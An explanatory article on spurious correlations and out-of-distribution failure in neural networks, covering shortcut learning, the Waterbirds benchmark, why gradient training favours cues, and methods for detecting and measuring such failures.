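# Spurious correlations and out-of-distribution failure in neural networks: how to judge when they are dangerous

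## What spurious correlations are and what has to be judged when a model fails

A spurious correlation, in machine learning, is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the data a model learned from but not in general. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass. A neural network, which is a program that learns its rules from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, can therefore recognise most cows by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered failures like this from image recognition, language processing, medicine and hiring. They argued that many of these are the same failure, in which the network passes the usual tests in a way its makers did not intend. Such a model does well in testing, often very well, so the problem appears only later, on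 cases where the cue no longer accompanies the right answer.

### Learning from examples

The examples form the training set. Each one pairs an input $x$ (a photograph, say) with the right answer $y$, which practitioners call the label. A feature is any property of the input that the network can compute and use, such as the colour of a corner, the texture of a patch or the outline of a beak. Training adjusts the network's numbers so that its answers $f(x)$ move closer to the labels. A loss function $\ell$ scores each answer, with a high score for a bad one, and the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

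$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

This formula doesn't account for why a model gives an answer. A model can lower the average as much by relying on grass as by relying on hooves, if grass appears with the label "cow" often enough.

A network can memorise its examples, so developers set aside a random part of the collection as a test set and measure accuracy there. This detects memorisation, but it cannot detect reliance on grass, because the cows in the test set stand on grass too.

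Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task: telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly, since the network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but that test could not distinguish the three rules because all of them give correct answers there. When the experimenters broke the link between position and object, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

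Shape is the core feature here, the property that the task is really about and that predicts the answer in every setting of interest. The position rule is a shortcut: a rule a network has learned that relies on a spurious correlation. (The toy result also depends on the type of network. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

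### What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians use the word "spurious" differently. They call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, and some of these correlations still predict well. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so a person could predict the tide fairly well from brightness alone, even though brightness does not cause the tide.

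Machine-learning researchers rarely check causes. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers call a correlation spurious for four reasons: the cue is irrelevant to the task, the cue fails on new data, no human would use the cue, or its use does harm. All four apply to their example, a well-known 2018 study in which a network learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Radiology technicians place a small metal token at the edge of the picture, and its position varies by hospital. The network used the token to identify the hospital, and could then make a decent guess from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia, with little information about the patient's lungs.

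The complaint about new data is the most useful of the four for judging a failure because people can test it, but it is incomplete. The token predicts well on scans from the same hospitals with the same habits, and stops predicting at a new hospital. Whether the correlation holds "in general" therefore depends on where people intend to use the model, and they have to settle that before they can argue about whether it has failed.

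Text has similar cues. In one standard language task, a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the paid workers who wrote the examples tended to put words like "never" and "nobody" in the contradictions. A model can score well by spotting those words. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes an experiment on large language models in which researchers made certain surnames correlate with certain personal attributes in artificial training data. The resulting models made false statements with high confidence, and the usual methods for detecting invented facts missed them.

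### Three kinds of shift

A shortcut does no visible damage until the data change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, meaning that the joint distribution $P(x, y)$ of inputs and answers differs between the two settings. An out-of-distribution failure is an error that such a shift causes in a model that did well on data like its training data. The distribution can differ in several ways, and confusing them leads to choosing the wrong repair.

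The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, may change while the right answer for any given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Most of the literature calls this covariate shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. Only $P(x)$ changes here, because a painted chair is still labelled a chair.

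Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. In a pandemic, one disease becomes far more common but produces the same symptoms as before, so $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. A patient with a given cough is now more likely to have that disease, and a model that still uses the old frequencies will under-diagnose it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends treating a change as label shift when the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

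In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same image can have a different correct label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays. A radiologist who would once have labeled certain hazy patches as bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, label them as COVID-19 pneumonia.

Liu and colleagues treat spurious correlation as a separate category, for a non-causal link that is present in training and changes afterwards. The cow on the beach fits this category, but it can also be seen as two of the shifts above at once, depending on the feature. The whole picture is an unusual input whose label has not changed. The relation between background and label has changed, however, because sand used to mean "no cow" and now sometimes means "cow". A network that relies on the animal may therefore be unaffected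 while one that relies on the background fails, even if their test scores were identical.

### Waterbirds

Researchers can rarely control the cue in real data sets, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set in which they could. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they sorted the species in an existing collection of bird photographs into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all other species). They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and put the remaining 5% of each on the opposite background.

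The task is to name the type of bird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue. The two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 pictures. For the test set, the experimenters spread each type of bird evenly over both backgrounds, mainly because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure.

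Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, usually one where cue and answer disagree. A standard network trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would get 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their share of the training set when they computed the average, so a developer testing on ordinary held-out data would see this high average.

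The pasted birds in Waterbirds look artificial, but the dataset is useful because researchers know what the spurious cue is, how strong it is and which images don't follow it. They almost never know all of this when a deployed model fails.

### Where the worry came from

The best-known story about spurious correlations is probably false. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it scored perfectly but then failed on new pictures. Someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

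*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects printed versions of the tank story going back to 1992. They differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network detected clouds, shadows, the time of day or an accident in developing the film. None leads back to a report of the experiment. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier and suggesting from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. His suggestion is the most likely origin of the story, but there is no sign that anyone confirmed it. The essay connects the talk with an Army project of the early 1960s whose image processing removed overall brightness. If that connection is right, Fredkin's guess was probably wrong.

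The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger. It acknowledges that some data sets are biased, but says models usually lose only some of their accuracy on a new data set. It cites a car detector from a 2011 study whose score fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on another collection of pictures. This is a fair reply to the tank story, but it is less reassuring about shortcuts, because their errors are concentrated in particular groups, and a modest drop in the average can hide a severe drop in one of them.

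*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) turned distribution shift from an engineering nuisance into a safety problem by listing it among five practical problems behind accidents with machine-learning systems. Some of the five arise because the designer gave the system the wrong objective. Under distribution shift, the objective may be right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were true, but poor or unrepresentative training data have given it false ones. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that learned on factory floors that harsh chemicals work and then uses them in an office. The robot might also meet an office pet, which it has never seen before, and try to wash it with soap.

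Amodei and colleagues worried most about failures that nobody notices. A network far from its training data often gives its wrong answers with high confidence, so a mistaken diagnosis may never reach a doctor for review, and a safety check that relies on a trained network may fail undetected. They therefore wanted a model in a new setting to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. They also pointed out that testing the common assumption that only the inputs have shifted requires correct labels from the new setting, which are usually missing.

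Later writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, changed the emphasis. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) focuses more on systems that stay competent after a shift but pursue harmful goals than on systems that become incompetent, such as the pet-washing robot. A robot that knew what a pet was and washed it anyway would call for a different response.

### Four questions about a failure

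Accuracy figures alone do not show which cue a model used. In the pneumonia study, poor results at unfamiliar hospitals showed that something was wrong, but only maps of the image regions that drove the network's output pointed to the metal token. Until someone identifies the cue, nobody can predict in which other cases the model will fail.

Another question is whether a more capable model would still make the error, and opinions differ. Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger data sets do not remove shortcuts, because systematic biases remain in them. The tank essay argues the opposite, that a network trained on many varied tasks gains more from general features than from tricks that work for one category. The dispute is still open, and large studies continue to address it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 public models that link images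 with text, and its title supports the first view.

When a model fails, we have to judge whether it represented the right answer internally. A network that labels a gull in a bamboo forest "landbird" may be unable to recognise the gull, or it may represent the gull correctly and still give the wrong answer, which is unreported knowledge. The two cases look the same from outside. Training on more varied examples is a natural remedy if the network cannot recognise gulls, but it is much less clear that this would help if it already can.

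When a model fails, one thing to judge is how much harm the error can do. Mislabeling a gull is harmless. Amodei and colleagues distinguish systems that only advise a person from systems that act directly, whose harm people may be unable to correct in time. Their example is a program that overloads a power grid because it wrongly and confidently perceives a shortage. Decisions are high-stakes when a single error does irreversible harm, and good average accuracy is very little reassurance for those decisions.

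## Why training settles on the wrong cue

In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds, a model can score well without using the birds at all. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training pictures in each of the dataset's four groups. The total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56 match the figures Sagawa and colleagues gave when they built the dataset.

| | Land background | Water background |
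|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that labels pictures by background alone, "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 pictures, or 95.0% of the set. It is wrong on the other 240, which make up the two minority groups, so its accuracy in both is zero. Labeling every picture "landbird" would already be right 77% of the time, so using the background adds 18 of the remaining 23 percentage points, and only the last five require information about the bird.

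### How little the exceptions count

Empirical risk minimisation specifies the quantity to minimise, the average loss over the training examples, and gradient descent is the procedure for minimising it. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's internal numbers (its weights) would reduce that loss, then moves them all slightly in the directions that would. Each training example contributes its own push to the weights, and the step follows the average of these pushes.

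Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied what this does in about the simplest task that contains a cue. In bird terms, let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ equals $y$ in every example. The cue $x_{\text{cue}}$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The model has two weights and answers with the sign of

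$$h = w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{cue}}\,x_{\text{cue}}$$

The model's loss on an example is $e^{-yh}$, which is large when the score $h$ and the label $y$ have opposite signs. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so each pushes the weights about equally hard. All of them push the core weight up. The cue weight is pushed up by the proportion $p$ of examples where the cue agrees with the label and down by the rest, for a net push of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. With the Waterbirds proportion, $p=0.95$, the net push is 0.90, so the cue weight starts out growing nine-tenths as fast as the core weight, even though the core feature always matches the label.

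One might expect later steps to undo this, since the exceptions now have the larger losses. A short calculation shows how weakly they do. The average loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{cue}})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{cue}})}$$

and the pushes on the cue weight cancel when $w_{\text{cue}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.47 for $p=0.95$. The cue weight settles there. The core weight keeps growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time $t$, because an example that the model already classifies with room to spare has almost no loss left and so hardly pushes. The cue weight relative to the core weight, $w_{\text{cue}}/w_{\text{core}}$, thus shrinks like $1/\ln t$. To halve it, one has to roughly square the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds of this form for a wider class of tasks, with an upper bound proportional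 to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}/\ln t$. The stronger the correlation, the longer the cue's influence lasts, and at $p=0.5$ it vanishes.

Once the core weight in the two-weight model exceeds the cue weight, the model answers correctly even when the cue flips, and it fails only if the cue is stronger in use than it was in training. The paper therefore also tested whether the proportion of examples in which the cue agrees with the label matters by itself in real networks. The experiment used two copies of a set of images, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. The agreeing copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than networks trained on equal numbers of each, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs.

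Results on Waterbirds roughly match this arithmetic. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped an ERM network after one pass through the training pictures, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the 95% and 0% expected from classifying by background alone. The network had been pretrained on other photographs, so it did not have to learn what objects look like from scratch. After 300 passes, an ERM network classified every training picture correctly, and its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 60.0%. The training loss was by then almost zero, so gradient descent had almost nothing left to correct.

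The same experimenters trained a network under a strong penalty on large weights, which kept it from fitting every picture. It got only 35.7% of its worst group right in training and 21.3% in testing. A network under such a limit has to get some pictures wrong, and missing a whole group lowers average accuracy least when the group is small. Missing all 56 waterbirds on land lowers it by 1.2 points.

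### Simple features come first

The cue is usually easier to learn than the core feature, although the argument from numbers treats them as equally easy. A patch of blue is easier to detect than the outline of a gull, and networks trained in the standard way tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They often cited it as good news because it helped explain why large networks do well on new data when they could have memorised the training data.

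In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) looked for harm caused by networks' preference for simple features. They give the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is right on most pictures but fails on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex and almost perfect. To make "simple" precise, they built artificial data in which each feature is a single number, and defined a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes. In the simplest feature, one class lies above zero and the other below, so a single straight boundary separates them. In harder features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

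The first data sets had one simple feature and many banded ones, and each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. After training, the experimenters shuffled some of the features among the examples, which made them unrelated to the label, and tested the network again. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network did no better than guessing. When they shuffled all the banded features at once, neither its accuracy nor its confidence changed. This held even with 249 banded features and one simple one.

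The pattern recurred with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit joined to a small photograph, a zero always with a car and a one always with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy. The photographs were also learnable, since a network that could use only the photographs reached 95.4%.

The digit predicted the label perfectly, but networks can also rely on a simple feature when more complex ones predict the label better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature until it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and kept seven-band features that predicted it perfectly. Networks given only the banded features reached 100% accuracy on test data. With the noisy feature added, networks of six different sizes reached between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling that one feature reduced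 their accuracy to chance. The researchers searched over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings and found no combination that helped, though they did not conclude that none exists.

The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, above the 95% possible from the noisy feature alone. Since they hadn't learned the bands, they had presumably memorized most of the examples that the noisy feature misclassifies.

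How far this applies beyond artificial data is less certain. Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a small network and a stylised data set, but they only conjectured that it holds widely and hypothesised that real spurious cues are simple. Later work has supported the general tendency. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single stage of computation between input and output. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reported that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and no obvious shortcut exists, because one group's examples are more complex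 for the model than another's. A balanced data set therefore doesn't rule out simplicity bias as the cause of a failure.

The extreme form, in which a network ignores the harder feature completely, looks less general. A network that used only the background would get close to 0% on the worst Waterbirds group, but the fully trained one gets 60.0%, so the birds do influence its answers. The 6.7% after one pass also doesn't prove that the background is simpler than the bird, since the imbalance in numbers would also push the network toward using the background.

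### Memorising the exceptions

The fully trained Waterbirds network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified two in five new pictures from the group it did worst on. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this kind of gap to memorisation, in which the network fits the common cases with the cue and each exception with details peculiar to that picture.

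A network can only do this if it is large enough. Overparameterised models have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit every training example. The experimenters trained classifiers of increasing size on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained image network. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss so that each of the four groups counted equally. The lowest worst-group error came from a small model with 90 combinations, which missed 17.7% of its worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. Models large enough to fit every training example had at least 42.4% error on their worst group, although their average error was lower. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair correlates with being female, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to over 60% in wide ones.

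A small model does badly with the shortcut under this weighting, because the exceptions now carry half of the total weight and it has no room to store them. A large model can store them, so its choice depends on which rule leaves fewer exceptions. In Waterbirds, the background rule leaves 240. A rule based on the bird leaves every picture in which the network misidentifies the bird, perhaps because of an odd pose or a poor photograph. If the network misidentifies more than 5% of all 4,795 birds, the background rule leaves fewer pictures to store.

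"Cheaper" has an exact meaning in the simplified linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on such a model tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. Each memorised example needs its own contribution to the weights, and the contributions add up. With $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ are exceptions, there is a solution based on the cue whose size obeys

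$$\lVert w_{\text{use-cue}}\rVert^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min}$$

while every solution that uses a noisy core feature and leaves the cue out has

$$\lVert w_{\text{use-core}}\rVert^2 \ge c\,n$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ don't depend on the number of examples. If the exceptions are a small enough share of the data, the cue wins.

Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this account. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when noise replaced the cue, and they did better than smaller models when the groups were equal in size. Increasing model size did harm only when the majority group was large and the cue was a clear enough signal relative to the core feature.

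The formal proof that a large model fails covers only data with at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception. Waterbirds has 19 for every exception, so the proof doesn't apply to it. In the experiments, greater size was harmful only when training gave rare groups extra weight. Under plain ERM, the worst-group error was high at every size, around 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, while the largest models had the lowest average error, at 4.2% and 4.6% respectively. A developer therefore can't simply blame an ERM model's failure on its size, because a smaller one would probably have failed too. Size matters more for whether reweighting and other training methods can counter the failure.

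### When the core feature would have been enough

Simplicity bias and memorisation explain reliance on the cue only when the core feature is more complicated or noisier than the cue. Yet in many real tasks the core feature seems adequate, as an animal's shape is for identifying a cow. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore studied only tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, a simple linear rule on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and the core feature's distribution stays the same after the shift. The cue takes only two values, carries no information about the core feature beyond what the label provides, and is a separate input to the model.

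Standard training still failed. In one test, a linear classifier had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with one extra input number representing background colour. The experimenters raised the correlation between colour and label in training from none to perfect, and completely reversed it in testing. Accuracy after the reversal fell steadily as the training correlation rose.

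Slow correction of the cue weight can't explain this. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary with the widest gap between itself and the nearest examples. In the two-weight bird task, that solution gives the cue no weight, so the cue influences the classifier only because training stopped too soon. With the digits, even the max-margin solution uses the cue.

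The difference lies in the variety of real examples. Finding the widest gap is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin, and the paper reports that these weights grow with the data set. It does not prove why, but suggests that a bigger sample contains more rare and difficult cases. A model could use the core feature for everything, which requires weights of size $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, large enough for the hardest examples in the whole set. Or it could use the cue for most examples and the core feature only to get the exceptions right. The exceptions are few and include fewer hard cases, so they need much smaller weights, of size $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$. Max-margin training arrives at the mixed strategy because its total weights are smaller.

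For easy tasks of this kind, and a cue that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, the authors showed that the cue's weight obeys

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1$$

Suppose the exceptions need weights one-sixteenth as large as the whole set does. The cue's weight is then at least 0.5. Flipping the cue moves a score by twice that weight, so by at least 1, which is enough to erase the margin of the closest examples. If the ratio is smaller, those examples are misclassified. If the groups are nearly equal, the ratio approaches 1 and the upper bound on the cue's weight approaches zero, so the model stops using the cue.

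The theorem concerns linear models, but experiments with a ResNet, a standard type of image network, were consistent with it. The researchers drew a line on small photographs in a colour that matched the class in training only, and accuracy fell by at least 10% in testing. In another experiment, on pictures of cats and dogs, most training pictures had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, but the tint was not correlated with the animal. When every test picture was greenish, accuracy dropped by at least 20%. The researchers traced this to a non-visual correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. Someone looking through the pictures for spurious cues would have missed it.

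Nagarajan and colleagues also showed that linear models do not rely on the cue in easy tasks where the groups are balanced both in number and in the weights they require. They expected complicated tasks and deep networks to add other ways of failing, and concluded that no single mechanism is responsible. Fixing one mechanism may therefore leave the others in place.

### When the cue carries real information

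Sometimes the core feature isn't clear enough in the data to determine the answer, and using the cue makes predictions more accurate. Pneumonia can be faint on an X-ray, so a network that recognises the hospital is more accurate on further scans from the same hospitals.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) makes this precise for linear regression with many input features, and extends the analysis to some overparameterised non-linear models. It measures reliance on the cue by changing the core part of an input, such as the boat in a picture, while keeping the original background. The measure is the covariance between the original input's true label and the model's output on the changed input. The paper proves a trade-off between this covariance and the test loss, which implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.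 The analysis concerns plain ERM, whereas the 2020 finding about model size concerned reweighted training.

In such cases better optimisation won't remove the shortcut, because the best solution under ERM uses it. Where the cue and the answer share a hidden common cause, more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Retraining with the cue removed and testing on ordinary data can identify these cases. If accuracy falls, the cue was probably providing information that the model could not get elsewhere. In the noisy-feature experiment by Shah and colleagues, removing the cue instead raised accuracy from about 95% to 100%, so the cue had been keeping the model from using better information.

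### Equal scores, different rules

In most of these experiments, more than one rule fits the training data well, and something other than the data determines which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but the models can behave very differently when the data distribution shifts.

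In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with empirical risk minimization (ERM) in three ways. Training to completion with default settings gave an average test accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights gave 95.8% and 37.8%, and training for a single pass gave 94.6% and 25.0%. A developer who chose by average accuracy would have taken the network with the strong penalty, although the default one did better on the worst group. On Waterbirds, two fully trained networks with different training objectives had nearly the same average accuracy, 97.3% and 97.4%, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9%.

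Ordinary training choices can thus change how heavily a network uses a cue while barely changing its average accuracy. Their effect also depends on the rest of the training setup. The strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under plain ERM, but Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that it raised it in large models whose training gave the rare groups extra weight. A developer who retrains a model after a failure and gets the same average accuracy still doesn't know whether the new model uses the same cue.

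## How to find the cue and measure the failure

A model's average accuracy is not enough to diagnose a failure. Developers usually start by naming a cue that the model might be using. They then measure accuracy separately on examples where the cue agrees with the right answer and examples where it disagrees. Next, they change only the cue and check whether the output changes. Finally, they test the model on data from a place that supplied no training examples. Any of these steps can mislead, and each needs something that developers often lack.

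### Naming a suspect

With images, people often start from maps of the regions that most influenced the output. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A map makes a tag easy to spot but helps much less with a cue that has no location, such as a slight tint over the whole picture. Because reading thousands of maps is slow, a tool called Spectral Relevance Analysis clusters them so that a person can review a few typical ones. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare.

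*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text data. A large language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code runs over the training data, and a statistical test keeps the patterns that accompany one label more often than expected by chance. A pattern must pass the test on two separate portions of the data.

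They tried this on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so the odds of a contradiction are that many times as high with the word as without it. Ten patterns passed the filters. Earlier researchers had already found most of them by hand, including negation and heavy word overlap between the two sentences.

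The method can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses cues such as topic or style. The model also may not use a pattern that exists in the data. One of the ten patterns, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither of the two models tested relied on it.

### Accuracy by group

Once developers suspect a cue, they divide the test cases by cue and right answer, as in Waterbirds with backgrounds and birds, and report worst-group accuracy beside the average. The two figures can be far apart on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The dataset records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities, such as a religion or a gender. Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives sixteen groups. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT, an older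 and fairly small language model, on these comments in the standard way. It classified 92.6% of test comments correctly overall, but 59.0% in its worst group.

This step needs group labels, which record whether the cue is present in each test case. Delzer and Bender point out that such labels rarely exist and that making them by hand is often infeasible. The patterns from UNMASK can partly replace them, since the code can sort any number of comments. The search recovered six of the eight identities without seeing the identity labels, missing only "male" and "female". It also found three patterns outside the official list, including derogatory language and frequent use of "you". A simpler search for the single words most associated with a label returned only insults.

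To check that the automatic groups were useful, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to retrain only the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same method with hand-labeled groups.

Accuracy measured on a small group is unreliable. If a group has 56 test cases and the model's true accuracy on such cases is 60%, chance will often move the measured accuracy by up to 13 points either way. Picking the lowest score from many groups also biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of sixteen groups, and each group has 100 test cases, the lowest measured score will be about 85% on average. Reporting each group's size with its score helps readers avoid reading too much into such a gap.

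Delzer and Bender used scarce data with a very strong correlation in both the training and validation sets, because hospitals often have to work with data like that. Developers use validation data to choose between models, but here the validation data held so few exceptions to the correlation that the choice became unreliable.

Even a real gap between groups may not be caused by the cue. Comments that mention a religion may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as irony or quotation. Grouping comments shows where the model fails, but editing the cue is a better test of whether the cue is responsible.

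### Changing only the cue

A counterfactual edit changes the cue in an input without changing the right answer. In Waterbirds, this would mean pasting the same gull onto a lake instead of a forest. If the output changes, the background influenced it.

UNMASK makes these edits in text automatically. One language model rewrites an example to remove the pattern, the code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model from another developer checks that the right answer still holds. Rejected edits go back for another attempt. For each accepted edit, the program compares the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the cue, $y_{\text{cue}}$, before and after:

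$$\Delta p = p(y_{\text{cue}} \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_{\text{cue}} \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

A clearly negative average means the cue had been pushing the classifier towards that label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used by the classifier if the average drop was statistically significant and larger than 3 percentage points.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Three of the patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa. The models differed even though both had learned from the same sentence pairs, so a list of cues from one model may not apply to its replacement.

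The method also needs to avoid false alarms. The researchers tested this on film reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism. Some words were strongly associated with one label, with average odds ratios of around 5, but removing any one of the 13 patterns common enough to test had no significant effect. This is the result one would hope for, because words of praise are part of the task, and an edit that keeps the review positive has to leave or insert other words that express the same opinion.

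An edit can change the right answer. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept it, so a few of the measured changes were correct responses to a changed question. Removing a pattern also usually alters something else, such as sentence length. When several patterns occurred together, UNMASK removed them together, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on what each one contributes. In a stricter test on CivilComments that removed one pattern at a time, BERT's count fell from ten to nine.

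Editing a cue out of an image can leave traces that change the output by themselves. If someone paints a tube out of an X-ray, for example, the smudge may be unlike anything in the training data. Making the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of the image gives a baseline for comparison. Removing a cue the network uses may also leave the output unchanged, because the network can still use another cue that carries the same information.

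### Testing at another site

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token did worse at hospitals that had supplied no training images.

The original test data could not reveal this, as an invented example shows. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have pneumonia at A and 20 at B. A rule that flags every patient from A finds 300 of the 320 cases, or 94%, and correctly clears 980 of the 1,680 other patients, without using any information about anyone's lungs. It would do about as well on new patients from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, it would have no basis for deciding whom to flag. Testing within hospital A alone would also expose the problem, because the rule flags everyone there, sick or well.

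Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) recounts a 2019 study of a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays labeled as collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model learned to use the drain as a cue. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and the detector finds 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20. Its overall detection rate is 84%, but its rate for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, is 40%.

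Testing at another hospital might well miss this failure. Doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the cue would still accompany the diagnosis, and the detector could score about as well as before. Measuring its performance separately on patients with and without drains would expose the problem in the original hospital's data. Drains are part of ordinary treatment, so they don't change reliably from one hospital to the next the way a local habit does, such as the metal token in the pneumonia study.

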